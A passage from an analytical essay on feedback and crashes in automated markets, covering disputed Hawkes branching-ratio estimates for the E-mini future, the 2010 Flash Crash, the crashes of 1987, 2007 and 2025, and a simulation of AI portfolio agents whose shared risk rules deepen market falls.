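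This example fits the speed explanation better than any reinforcing loop does, because every order is meant to reduce the gap and the only change is a faster reaction. But the failure comes from combining a fast program with slow deliveries. Halving the delivery time as well would bring kT back to 1. A program that counted the goods on order would settle at any speed, because it would stop reordering the same missing goods.

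### Has faster trading raised n?

Faster trading would not change n if it sped up every reaction equally, and whether it did has to be measured. The longest record comes from the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract on the main US share index that trades electronically in Chicago. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted the Hawkes model to 24.3 million changes in the contract's mid-price, the average of the best offers to buy and to sell, from January 1998 to August 2010. They estimated n separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Sornette is also a co-author of the Foresight review.

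Filimonov and Sornette found that n was about 0.3 until the middle of 2000. It rose to 0.6 by the autumn of 2002 and 0.7 by the end of 2006, and from 2007 it stayed between 0.7 and 0.8, with spikes to 0.9. By the formula, one outside event led to a total of about 1.4 price changes at the start of the period and between three and five at the end. They attributed the rise to automated trading. It coincided with the spread of high-frequency trading, which made up less than a tenth of US share orders in the early 2000s and, by industry estimates, more than 60 percent of trading in 2009.

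More trading might have raised n simply by producing more events per minute. To check, the researchers kept the number of price changes on each day but scattered them at random through the day, then fitted the model again. The new values of n were well below the real ones. Two days in spring 2010 also suggest that heavier trading alone does not raise n. Volume rose to about five times the top of its usual range on both 27 April, when Standard & Poor's cut Greece's credit rating, and 6 May, the day of the Flash Crash. On 27 April n stayed within its normal range, but on 6 May it climbed from an average of 0.72 to 0.95.

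In measuring n, Filimonov and Sornette treat all price changes as equal, whatever their size or direction. A price that moves up and down a thousand times can therefore have a high n and still end near where it started, whereas the price of the fly book rose at every step. A high n shows that price changes set off more price changes, but showing that a price is running away in one direction takes further evidence.

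Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, reached a different answer using data from the same contract. They let an event's influence fade quickly at first and then ever more slowly, with no single time scale, so that a price change could still have a faint effect weeks later. They fitted the model to two months of data at a time. The estimate of n stayed around 1 from 1998 to 2011, while the shortest reaction time fell exponentially, at close to the pace of improvements in computer chips. A second method, which assumes no particular shape for the fading, also gave a total of 1.

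Hardiman and colleagues explain the earlier result by how much of the feedback falls within the measurement window. In their model, the share of an event's influence that arrives later than a time H is (τ₀/H)^0.15, where τ₀ is the shortest reaction time. About a third of the influence arrives more than 30 minutes after the event if τ₀ is one second, but only about a sixth if τ₀ is a hundredth of a second. As reactions get faster, a 30-minute window captures more of the feedback even though the total has not changed. To test this, they simulated markets in which n was exactly 1 and only the reaction time shrank, then applied the 2012 procedure. The resulting estimates of n were below 1 and rose over the years, much like the 2012 curve.

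If they are right, the market is the same film played faster, to use the Foresight review's image. They write that bursts of activity are "just as inevitable now as they were in 1998" but unfold over much shorter times. An n of exactly 1 is hard to accept, though, because the average rate of events, μ/(1 − n), is then infinite unless μ is zero. Their best fit therefore implies a market in which news triggers almost nothing. They acknowledge that nobody has a detailed mechanism to explain why n should be exactly 1 in markets.

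Filimonov and Sornette replied with *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013; published in a journal in 2015). They mainly object that any clustering registers as feedback in the model. The daily number of price changes can vary by a factor of two to five within two months. They simulated days on which price changes arrived at random, so that the true n was 0, and gave each day as many changes as the real market had on that date. When they fitted the model to these data in two-month blocks, the estimated n was close to 1 for almost the whole of 1998 to 2012. Smaller differences also distort the estimate. When they joined two stretches that both had an n of 0.5 but whose background rates differed by 40 percent, the estimate was 0.9.

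News can cause the same error. On 18 September 2007 the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75 percent when forecasters expected 5, and trading jumped. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the usual rise and fall of activity within a day, but this burst was much larger, so their method would count much of it as the market's reaction to itself. The standard check on the quality of a fit does not expose the mistake, because data with varying activity and no feedback can pass the check when modelled as a market at n = 1.

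The reply also disputes a calculation by Hardiman and colleagues. Filimonov and Sornette searched the whole range of possible values for Hardiman's model, fitted to data from March and April 2001, and found the best fit at n = 0.075. A search that starts in the wrong place stops at a poorer fit with n = 1.105, close to what Hardiman and colleagues had reported. This weakens the claim that n was always 1, but it gives little support to the 2012 estimates, which put n between 0.3 and 0.6 for the same two months, at least four times as high. The same exhaustive search also gave values between about 0.8 and 1.1 after 2006, although Filimonov and Sornette argue that day-to-day changes in activity push such figures up.

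Each side has shown that the other's method can produce its published result from a simulated market where that result is false. A market with n constant at 1 can appear to have a rising n, and a market with n at 0 can appear to have n constant at 1. Neither simulation settles what happened in the real market. The two groups do agree that feedback within half an hour has grown, which Hardiman and colleagues attribute to algorithmic and high-frequency trading. This short-term feedback matters most to somebody who needs ten minutes to intervene, because reactions that arrive the next day leave time to act. Faster trading did raise feedback in this narrower sense, because more of it now arrives before people can intervene.

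### Estimates since 2015

Later work has mostly put n below 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, let the background rate vary within and between days, using statistical criteria to decide how freely. For the E-mini and euro-dollar trading, their estimates of n changed little with the length of the window and were usually far from 1. They estimate that holding the background rate constant causes little error in windows of up to two hours but can add as much as 0.3 to n over several days, enough to turn 0.7 into 1. They also found that n was higher at times of day when automated decisions seemed to dominate and there was little news. This fits the idea that automation adds feedback, but it cannot show whether speed or shared rules are responsible.

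Wehrli and Sornette (2022), in *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks*, estimated n at about 0.8 for the E-mini over three months of 2019 and about 0.6 for the euro in 2016. The E-mini figure is at the top of the range that Filimonov and Sornette gave for 2007 to 2010. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows little sign that another decade of faster machines raised n much. They also found signs that n depends on which events are counted, since estimates based only on large price moves were higher and at times reached or passed 1.

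These results come from one research group, which used a flexible background. If that background can follow every rise in activity, it can absorb real slow feedback and make the estimate of n too low. The 2013 reply acknowledges this, noting that a background close to the total rate would push n towards 0.

*Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026), an independent check on individual shares, shows how much the answer depends on the data. It covers eight heavily traded US stocks over fourteen months from November 2016. A US share trades on more than a dozen exchanges, and a central processor merges their quotes into one feed. When a price moves, the exchanges' updates reach the processor a fraction of a millisecond apart, so a single move is often recorded as two. In most of these stocks, about half of all changes were of this kind. The model treats the second of two events so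 close together as triggered by the first. When Lee counted only prices that lasted at least a millisecond, the feedback within one second fell to about a third of its value in the raw feed. After this cleaning, the median n ranged from 0.32 for Bank of America to 0.65 for Target. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this error cannot explain the earlier dispute about it.

In a rough comparison across the stocks in Lee's data, those with faster loops had more feedback. Target and Activision Blizzard had the highest n, about 0.65 against 0.32 to 0.56 for the other six, and their price changes lost influence two to three times as quickly. Within a single stock, the link between pace and feedback was weaker. Months with twice as many price changes had about 40 percent more feedback within one second, but the speed at which influence faded barely changed. Lee treats the 40 percent as an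 upper bound because feedback itself produces price changes. On days when investors reacted to a company's earnings, feedback within a second was twice its ordinary level, although the same programs were presumably trading on the same machines. Changes in what traders had to react to seem to have affected n more than changes in pace did.

Estimates from other markets vary widely. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) puts n at 0.75 for bitcoin's price. It also cites values of 0.8 for the BitMEX cryptocurrency exchange in spring 2019, 0.4 to 0.7 for commodities such as sugar and wheat, and near 1 for share indices. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, found clustering close to the critical point in the data packets that the Chicago exchange sends out for Nasdaq-100 futures. This result does not contradict the lower figures,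 because the packets carry every change to the orders on offer, and most of those changes do not move the price. Maciejewski leaves open why orders reach the exchange so close together.

Better data may not narrow the range much. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) shows why a finite record gives a far better estimate of the fast part of a loop's feedback than of the total. An event that an earlier one triggered after a very long delay looks almost the same in the record as an event from outside, and the distance between n and 1 depends on those slow events. Lee therefore proposes reporting the feedback that arrives within one second and within ten seconds, which can be estimated well from the data, instead of the total. An exchange deciding how quickly it must be able to halt trading needs the same kind of figure, measured over the time that a halt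 takes.

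## What drove the Flash Crash of 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour, most of it in under five minutes, and then recovered. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, call this the most notable market-wide failure that algorithmic trading has produced. Five months after the crash, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report. Most later arguments start from its timeline but dispute what drove the crash.

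### From the first sale to the halt

The regulators traced the fall to the E-mini, the S&P 500 future that Filimonov and Sornette studied. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' account of how it began. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in prices. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the market's volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

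The fund's program was set to sell contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, which created a feedback loop. When other traders bought its contracts and resold them, volume rose and the program sold faster. If each contract it sold had led to more than about eleven contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would have kept speeding up by itself, because 9 percent of eleven is about one.

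At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders, investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling shares or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This supported the price of E-minis but passed the selling on to the share market. According to Min and Borch, other high-speed programs treated the growing number of sell orders as a signal that prices would drop further, so they sold too, and the lower prices drew in more sellers. Filimonov and Sornette measured a branching ratio that reached 0.95 that day, which is consistent with most price changes being reactions to earlier ones.

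By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,600 a minute. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's number. The fund's average pace would have used these up in 24 seconds. But CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, reported that several participants sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second and that the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2 percent. That rate of selling was about fifty times the fund's average.

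The exchange then automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard takes effect when a chain of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, would move the E-mini more than 6 points. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a single reopening price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices steadied. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

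### Why shares kept falling

Many share prices did not recover when the futures price did. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. *"Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010* (Lee, Cheng and Koh, 2011) gives times for three large companies. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own safeguard, which suspended automatic trading in a share when its price moved too far.

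| Share | NYSE safeguard triggered | Lowest price | Time of lowest price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |

All three reached their lowest prices after the E-mini had reopened, and two did so more than a minute after the NYSE had slowed trading. The NYSE could slow only its own trading, while the same shares traded on a dozen other national exchanges and more than 40 other venues. The Chicago exchange could stop every trade in the E-mini because it traded nowhere else.

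Delayed data made the crash worse. Trading firms buy fast price feeds from each exchange and check them against the slower merged feed. That afternoon the NYSE's own feeds ran about 0.008 seconds late on average, but its data in the merged feed ran more than 20 seconds late for several shares. When the feeds disagreed, many firms' programs stopped trading in case their data were wrong. Falling prices also triggered firms' internal loss limits, which reduced or halted their trading. Brokers sent orders to Nasdaq instead of the NYSE, and the surge overwhelmed Nasdaq's systems.

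The regulators concluded that the data pauses did not play a dominant role, whereas Min and Borch side with researchers who think the pauses were critical. Late share data from New York is very unlikely to have started the fall in a future traded in Chicago, but it may well explain why some shares fell much further than the future did.

### What the fast traders did

The exchange gave the CFTC a record of every E-mini trade and the accounts on both sides, and Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trades from 3 to 6 May. More than 15,000 accounts had traded. Among those that bought and sold all day while holding small positions, the researchers called the 16 busiest High Frequency Traders and the rest, which traded much less often, Market Makers. The High Frequency Traders accounted for about 34 percent of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29 percent on the day itself.

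The High Frequency Traders and Market Makers had little room to absorb the selling. On any of the four days, the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. In the minutes before the collapse, investors taking longer-term positions sold some 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. Other traders, probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time, bought most of the difference.

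The researchers then checked whether the fast traders behaved differently as prices fell. For each second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with price changes in that second and the previous 20 seconds. During the 13 minutes and 28 seconds of the fall, this relationship was almost the same as on ordinary days for High Frequency Traders, but it changed for Market Makers.

Even in normal trading, the fast traders were likely to push a price further in the direction it was moving. Over the three days before the crash, they made 34 percent of the purchases that accepted an existing offer, but 58 percent of the last hundred contracts bought before the price rose a step. They sold in the same way just before the price fell. Shortly before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, nearly twice the number of buy orders left at 2:45:28, and the price dropped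 further. This behavior did little harm when there were plenty of buyers, but it helped to exhaust the market when there were few, much as Clearfield and Weatherall's sandpile comparison would suggest.

This finding has two weaknesses. Thirteen minutes is a short time in which to detect a change in behavior, so a change could have occurred without showing clearly in the data. The record also contains only completed trades, so it would not show the buy orders of a firm that cancelled them and stopped trading. Such withdrawals are what the data pauses would have caused.

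Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) judged fast traders less favorably in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*. They found 148 flash crashes in 37 large French shares during 2013 by looking for sharp moves in one direction that the shares' ordinary volatility could not explain. In one, shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35 percent in 15 minutes on 25 June, then partly recovered. The French regulator had classified each trader as a specialist high-frequency firm, an investment bank with high-frequency operations or a slower trader. Most of the crashes began with fast trading by investment banks and their clients, who seemed to have information about the share. Traders whom the exchange rewarded for quoting prices all day then made the crashes worse, especially when several shares fell at once. Slower traders did most of the buying, at reduced prices.

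The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they define fast traders differently. Kirilenko and colleagues selected accounts that never held large positions, which would exclude a bank that quickly built one up. Bellia and colleagues counted such banks as fast traders, and the banks started most of the crashes in Paris. So the American evidence shows that the 16 accounts did not change their behavior, but it does not rule out that fast trading can deepen a fall.

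### When arbitrage stopped

Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally a fund that sells heavily in Chicago can reach buyers in other markets, because arbitrageurs buy its contracts and quickly sell elsewhere. If arbitrageurs withdraw, a large seller "only meets local buyers" (Menkveld, 2017). Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *The flash crash* that this happened on 6 May.

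Yueshen gives the main results in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge). Just before the crash, prices of the same share diverged across venues, and the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At the widest gap, sellers were offering the E-mini for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. An arbitrageur could have made roughly $550 on each contract, compared with a smallest price step of $12.50. Hardly anyone can have been taking that profit, or the gap would have closed. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling into a market cut off from others cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the sale's value.

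This account is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the structure explanation, in which tight links spread damage and looser links contain it, because the fund's losses grew as the links loosened. A link between markets carries buying power as well as selling pressure. Early in the sale, arbitrage spread the selling from the futures contract to shares. When arbitrage later failed, the fund lost access to buyers in other markets, who had been its slack in Perrow's sense. Cutting that link early in the sale would have protected the share market but made the futures price fall faster.

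Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Price gaps that appeared before the crash could have caused it, but something else could have caused both. For example, firms that could not trust their data would have stopped both arbitrage and share purchases at the same moment.

### A normal accident made worse by its safety devices

Min and Borch apply Perrow's theory of normal accidents to the crash. They attribute the market's interactive complexity to its many venues and its thousands of participants, each with its own strategy, whose combined reactions nobody can predict. They attribute its tight coupling to programs that watch the list of outstanding orders and respond within microseconds or less. A change in futures prices in Illinois reaches share trading in New Jersey in milliseconds. They interpret the crash as a normal accident, in which a single large sale spread through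 these links and became a failure of the whole market. Like Perrow, they count speed as part of tight coupling, so their account does not show how much speed contributed to the failure and how much the links did.

The study's evidence comes from 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, and from fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that trades futures using machine learning. The fieldwork included interviews with 18 people, three visits and a review of 324 pages of internal documents. For the crash itself, the study relies on official reports and hearings. The fieldwork shows how firms controlled their risks at least seven years after the crash, but is only indirect evidence of what they did on the day.

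Some safety devices protect a single firm but harm the market. A stop-loss order limits its owner's losses, but the sale pushes the price down and can trigger the next firm's stop-loss. Nobody can foresee this, because the orders stay hidden until the price reaches them. Checking one data feed against another is also sensible for a single firm, but on 6 May many firms ran the same check on the same late data and withdrew from the market at about the same time.

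Such a withdrawal can look reasonable to the firm making it, as it did at Tyler Capital in February 2017. A ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that the firm's network provider had laid far apart in case one failed. The firm's trading program kept running on a server beside the exchange in Illinois, but staff in London could no longer monitor it closely. Within 30 minutes they had assessed the problem, rejected a slower monitoring tool as inadequate and cancelled all the firm's orders with a kill switch. The decision was cautious and probably right, but if most buyers made it at the same time, the market would have few buyers left.

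Min and Borch also argue that the safeguards of 6 May may bear out Perrow's warning about safety devices. The firms' own pauses and loss limits do fit the warning, because they removed individual buyers at the worst time while the selling continued. Min and Borch apply the argument to trading halts as well, although they report that both markets rebounded after the exchange's pause in Chicago. That pause stopped sales and purchases together and let new orders arrive.

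It is harder to say whether the crash was a normal accident in Perrow's later, stricter sense, which requires that everyone involved tried hard to avoid the accident. Firms that shut down because their data looked suspect were being careful. The fund was less careful, since it could have set its program to stop selling below some price. It might answer that nobody would expect such a sale to cause a crash. The sale produced the largest change in any trader's position that year, but it made up less than 1.6 percent of the more than 4.8 million E-mini contracts traded that day.

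### A slower market and a five-second halt

For the slowing test, suppose that every program, exchange and data feed had run at a tenth of its speed, with the same rules and links. The fund's program would have needed about three hours to finish selling. The fast traders capped their positions by number of contracts, not by time, so they would have stopped buying at the same point, and loss limits would have triggered at the same prices. The automated part of the market would have followed the same course more slowly.

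In a slower market, though, the fall would have taken two and a quarter hours instead of 13 minutes, long enough for slower investors to see that shares had become cheap without any news to explain it. Slower traders did most of the buying in the Paris crashes. On the few New York trading floors still working on 6 May, human specialists, whose job included buying in a falling market, limited some of the damage even at the crash's actual speed. So the slower market would probably have fallen sharply without running out of buyers. By this test, speed was a cause of the last stage of the crash, because it left too little time for the people who might have ended it to act.

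Speed explains less about the first 13 minutes, when the fund had time to look at the price and stop its program. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the fund kept selling until 2:51.

The fund sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the halt and the other 40,000 in the five and a half minutes after it. It sold about 7,300 a minute after the halt, nearly three times its earlier pace, yet the price rose. Heavy selling by the fund was therefore not enough to sink the market when buyers were present. The regulators' percentage implies that the E-mini had more than 100,000 buy orders that morning, enough to match the entire sale. If firms' programs had been less ready to withdraw as prices fell, the same sale at the same speed might have caused only a modest fall. No one can test this on the real market, and the size of the effect is unknown.

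The five-second halt was the only intervention that day immediately followed by a recovery. It was ten times as long as the final half-second plunge, which is ample time for a program to place a new order, though few people could have made a decision in five seconds. As a way of slowing the market, it seems too short to matter, since it added less than 1 percent to a fall that had lasted 808 seconds. CME's own explanation was that the pause allowed "liquidity to come into the market", meaning that it gave buyers time to arrive.

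The halt also broke the loop. While no trades took place, the price could not fall, so it could not trigger more stop-loss orders or cause more programs to sell. The reopening auction then matched the waiting orders at one price, instead of letting each sale push the next one lower. Procter & Gamble and Accenture shares give this explanation some support. The NYSE slowed trading in both, but orders could still go to other exchanges, and the prices kept falling for more than a minute. The comparison is imperfect because late data also affected those shares but not the futures contract.

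The price might also have started to recover without a halt. None of the 148 crashes in Paris triggered the exchange's safeguards, and prices there typically recovered anyway. But the E-mini was in more danger because it had almost no buy orders left, and it might have fallen much further before recovering.

The five-second halt both stopped trades and gave buyers time to return, so its success does not show which effect mattered more. Pauses on the Chicago exchange last from 5 to 20 seconds depending on the contract, and comparing contracts might show whether longer pauses bring in more buyers. But the longer pauses could apply to more thinly traded contracts, where buyers are slower to return whatever the exchange does.

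## Do automated systems crash together because they react fast or because they react alike?

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading was very fast and many firms reacted in the same way, so that crash alone cannot show whether speed or similarity mattered more. Comparing crashes that unfolded at very different speeds helps separate the two. The crashes of October 1987, August 2007 and October 2025 took anywhere from under an hour to several days, and in each, many investors or their lenders followed much the same rule for selling after a loss.

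### Three crashes at different paces

Portfolio insurance was a service that US institutions bought in the 1980s to limit their losses on shares. A formula set how much of a portfolio to hold in shares, and the further prices fell, the less it allowed. Suppose a client with $100 million never wants to drop below $80 million, and holds three times the $20 million difference, or $60 million, in shares. If share prices fall 10 percent, the portfolio is worth $94 million and the formula now allows three times $14 million, or $42 million. The client still has $54 million in shares, so it must sell $12 million, a fifth of the original holding.

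Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, reports that formulas of this type governed $60–90 billion of shares in October 1987, and that a handful of institutions did much of the selling. If every formula had worked like the one above, a 10 percent fall would have required sales of $12–18 billion. Those sales would have lowered prices further, which would have required more sales.

US share prices fell by about 10 percent in the three trading days to Friday 16 October, and the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent on Monday. Institutions had the weekend to suspend their formulas, but each client had bought protection against this kind of fall and had little reason to give it up alone. Anyone who understood the formulas could also predict more sales, and so had a reason to sell first.

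In August 2007 the sellers were quantitative funds, which pick shares with statistical models. They bought shares their models rated highly and bet against those rated poorly, largely with borrowed money, and many models favored the same shares. In the week of 6 August at least one large fund probably closed its positions quickly. That moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and these funds cut their borrowing by closing the same positions, which caused further losses. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost about 30 percent in a week and took in $3 billion of new money. Most of the losses came over three days, and prices rebounded on the Friday. Managers had several nights to decide what to do, but they could see only their own losses, not who else held the same shares.

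The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 was much faster. At 8:50 p.m. UTC, after US share trading had closed, President Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports. Many traders had bought cryptocurrency with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically sold a trader's holdings once their value no longer exceeded the loan by a set margin. White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* gives the example of a trader who puts up $10,000, borrows $90,000 and buys $100,000 of bitcoin on the exchange Binance. Binance required holdings worth at least 10 percent more than the debt, or $99,000, so it would sell the whole position after a 1 percent fall. The sale then pushed the price down toward the next trader's limit.

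Bitcoin lost at least 10 percent within minutes, and the median cryptocurrency lost about 54 percent. Ved, in *The Great De-Leveraging*, counts more than $3.5 billion of forced sales on centralized exchanges within an hour and more than $5 billion over the day, about 17 times the usual amount. White puts the total at more than $19 billion, as does FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). The accounts may cover different exchanges, but none explains the gap.

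Shared price data added to the selling. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about $0.67 on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. According to FTI Consulting, margin systems valued the token at Binance's own price, which pushed thousands of accounts below their margin limits. Many of them would have stayed solvent if the systems had used prices from several exchanges. Binance later paid $283 million to users whose positions it had wrongly liquidated.

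| | October 1987 | August 2007 | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule | Hold fewer shares as the portfolio nears its floor | Cut borrowing after losses | Sell a borrower's holdings when they barely cover the loan |
| What made the sales coincide | Similar formulas | Similar holdings | Similar margin limits and falling prices everywhere |
| Scale | $60–90 billion of shares under the formulas | One fund lost about 30 percent | $5 billion to $19 billion of forced sales |
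| Duration | Four trading days | About three trading days | Mostly under an hour |
| Time to act | A weekend | Several nights | Minutes for many borrowers |

The two slower crashes show that a common selling rule can do great damage even when people have days to respond. Speed may still be harmful. All three cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they provide no evidence of how often slow and fast markets crash.

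Speed did matter in 2025, because adding collateral usually meant converting ordinary money into cryptocurrency, which was slow, and several exchanges froze or failed while borrowers were trying. If every exchange had taken 100 times as long over each step, many borrowers could have saved their positions, and the fall would probably have been smaller. But less borrowing would also have helped, at any speed. A trader who put up $10,000 and borrowed $30,000 could have kept the position until the price fell 17.5 percent, and bitcoin's low was about 15 percent below its price that morning. Conventional brokers typically allow two to four times the trader's own money, by White's account, while crypto exchanges routinely offer 100 times or more.

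### How a common rule makes a fall grow

Kohli's paper includes a formula for the loop in these crashes. It multiplies three quantities to get the loop gain, κ:

κ = share of the market that follows the rule × amount the rule sells per unit of price fall × price fall caused per unit sold

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − κ)

The arithmetic is the same as for the branching ratio. An initial fall of 2 percent grows to 10 percent when κ is 0.8, and it does not stop by itself when κ is 1 or more.

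Similar reactions affect the first quantity. If half the followers switch to a rule of not selling after a fall, κ halves. Spreading out the prices at which followers sell helps less, because each sale can push the price down to the next follower's limit, as happened to crypto borrowers with different amounts of debt. The outcome depends on how much selling each further percent of decline sets off.

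The formula has no term for speed, but speed affects the last quantity, because a sale moves the price further when there are few buyers, and buyers who have left need time to come back. The same sales therefore lower the price less over a week than over ten minutes. FTI Consulting reports that the bitcoin orders available at the best prices shrank by more than 90 percent on key exchanges on 10 October. If each sale then moves the price ten times as far, a κ of 0.1, which adds only 11 percent to a fall, becomes 1.

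### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli, an independent researcher, built the simulation to study whether a newer common rule, shared by millions of AI agents, would deepen a crash, and what would prevent that. Wealth managers have begun to use such agents to read the news, choose a client's portfolio, check its risk and place the trades.

The simulated market contains 20 large US companies, and its underlying daily returns are drawn in blocks from real returns between 1990 and 2022. Each client's agent forms a view of which shares will do well and applies risk rules every day. Half the agents follow a volatility target, which cuts holdings when recent price swings are large. Three in ten have a drawdown control, which halves a client's holdings after they fall 15 percent from their peak. The agents' trades move prices, and the next day's risk checks react to the new prices.

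Kohli's main measure, here called tail liquidation, is based on how far the agents' own trades push down the whole market over five days. It is the fall that only 1 percent of five-day periods exceed. Tail liquidation was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent.

Kohli then gave the same views to conventional automated advisers, which reviewed each client every 21 trading days, on staggered dates, and checked risk only at the review. The AI agents caused 1.47 to 1.90 times as much tail liquidation, depending on how much of the market they managed. The margin of error is wide, and at a 5 percent share the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, from three pairs of runs.

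This comparison changes both pace and synchrony. The conventional advisers react more slowly, and they react on different days because their review dates are staggered. Kohli did not test pace alone, which would have meant reviewing every client monthly on the same date. The trials of possible remedies come closer to separating pace from synchrony. In these trials, agents managed 5 percent of the market and one AI provider served about 80 percent of clients, matching its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

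| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
| --- | --- |
| Spread clients evenly over ten AI providers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Vary the risk rules from client to client | −52% (±6) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Cap the agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) |
| Vary the rules, spread the trades and cap trading | −63% (±4) |

Varying the risk rules gave the best evidence here that similar reactions matter more than speed. The agents still checked every client daily and traded immediately, yet tail liquidation fell by 52 percent, compared with 32 to 47 percent when slow, staggered advisers replaced the agents. The test did not fully separate similarity from speed, because Kohli also varied how far back each risk model looked, so some agents reacted later than others. Adding staged trades and the cap to the varied rules then reduced the remaining tail liquidation by only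 about a quarter.

Spreading trades over five days, which slows the agents down, also worked. Part of the gain may come from how Kohli measures the damage, since a sale that takes ten days partly falls outside a five-day window. That cannot explain the whole effect of the three measures together, because they also reduced the largest agent-caused fall by an average of 62 percent when Kohli replayed seven historical crises. Agents that spread their trades also traded less, turning over about 0.6 times the portfolio a year instead of about 1. They probably dropped some sales because the market had recovered before they finished, and a defender of the speed explanation can fairly count this as a benefit of slowing down.

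The better remedy depended on the rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the rules cut tail liquidation by 65 percent, while spreading trades cut it by only 19 percent. Every agent sees the same market swings, and trading more slowly doesn't change that signal. When every agent used a drawdown control, spreading trades cut tail liquidation by 34 percent, while varying the rules cut it by 8 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Varying the rules adds little here because clients hold different amounts of shares and so already reach their loss limits at different times. Portfolio insurance and margin limits also respond to losses, so Kohli's results suggest that slower selling would have helped more in 1987 and 2025 than more varied limits.

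The pace of the original shock also mattered. With agents managing 10 percent of the market, Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash ended 8.6 percentage points lower than without them. The replay of the slow 2008 decline ended 1.5 points higher, because the agents sold early and bought back before the lowest point. This fits the argument by economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe.

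None of this was strictly a runaway failure. The agents' selling never became explosive at any market share Kohli studied, because in the model each further sale moves the price less than the one before. Kohli also built an index to forecast tail liquidation and tested it on simulated markets not used to fit it. The index forecast equally well without κ. So most of the damage came from many agents selling at the same time, and little from their sales triggering more sales. When Kohli made price impact proportional to sales and gave every agent risk rules, tail liquidation rose from 3.1 to 10.5 percent as the agents' market share grew from 5 to 20 percent.

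The simulation has other limits. Its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. It has no rival traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell just ahead of them. Its smallest unit of time is a day, so it cannot show what happens when selling takes place within minutes, too fast for people to respond, which is the case where the speed explanation is strongest.

### Shared views and synchronized actions

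The lack of benefit from ten AI providers is surprising, because the agents' views were alike. Kohli calculates that all the clients' views together had about as much variety as those of two independent investors. Spreading clients perfectly across providers would raise that only to the equivalent of 3.5, because models from different companies often agree.

But a view usually concerns which shares to prefer. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's, so agents with the same views push individual prices apart without lowering the whole market. A market-wide fall requires agents to cut all their holdings at once, which risk rules make them do. When Kohli gave the agents stronger views, price distortions between shares rose from 3.3 to 4.5 percent, while market-wide selling barely changed.

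Quantitative funds had this problem with shared views in 2007. They were closing bets on some shares and against others, and broad share indexes ended that week close to where they began. More varied models might have protected the funds, though Kohli's agents gained little from a wider choice of providers. Tailoring views more closely to each client reduced the distortions by 10 to 15 percent.

Shared views can also move the whole market if they are wrong about the market overall. Kohli fed a falsely pessimistic reading of the news to the agents for five days. When it reached every provider, the market fell by 1.2 percent, however clients were distributed among them. The market fell by 1.05 percent when the reading reached only a provider with 80 percent of clients, and by 0.19 percent when it reached only one of ten equal providers. Having many providers limits the damage from a mistake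 at one of them, but not from a mistake they all make.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

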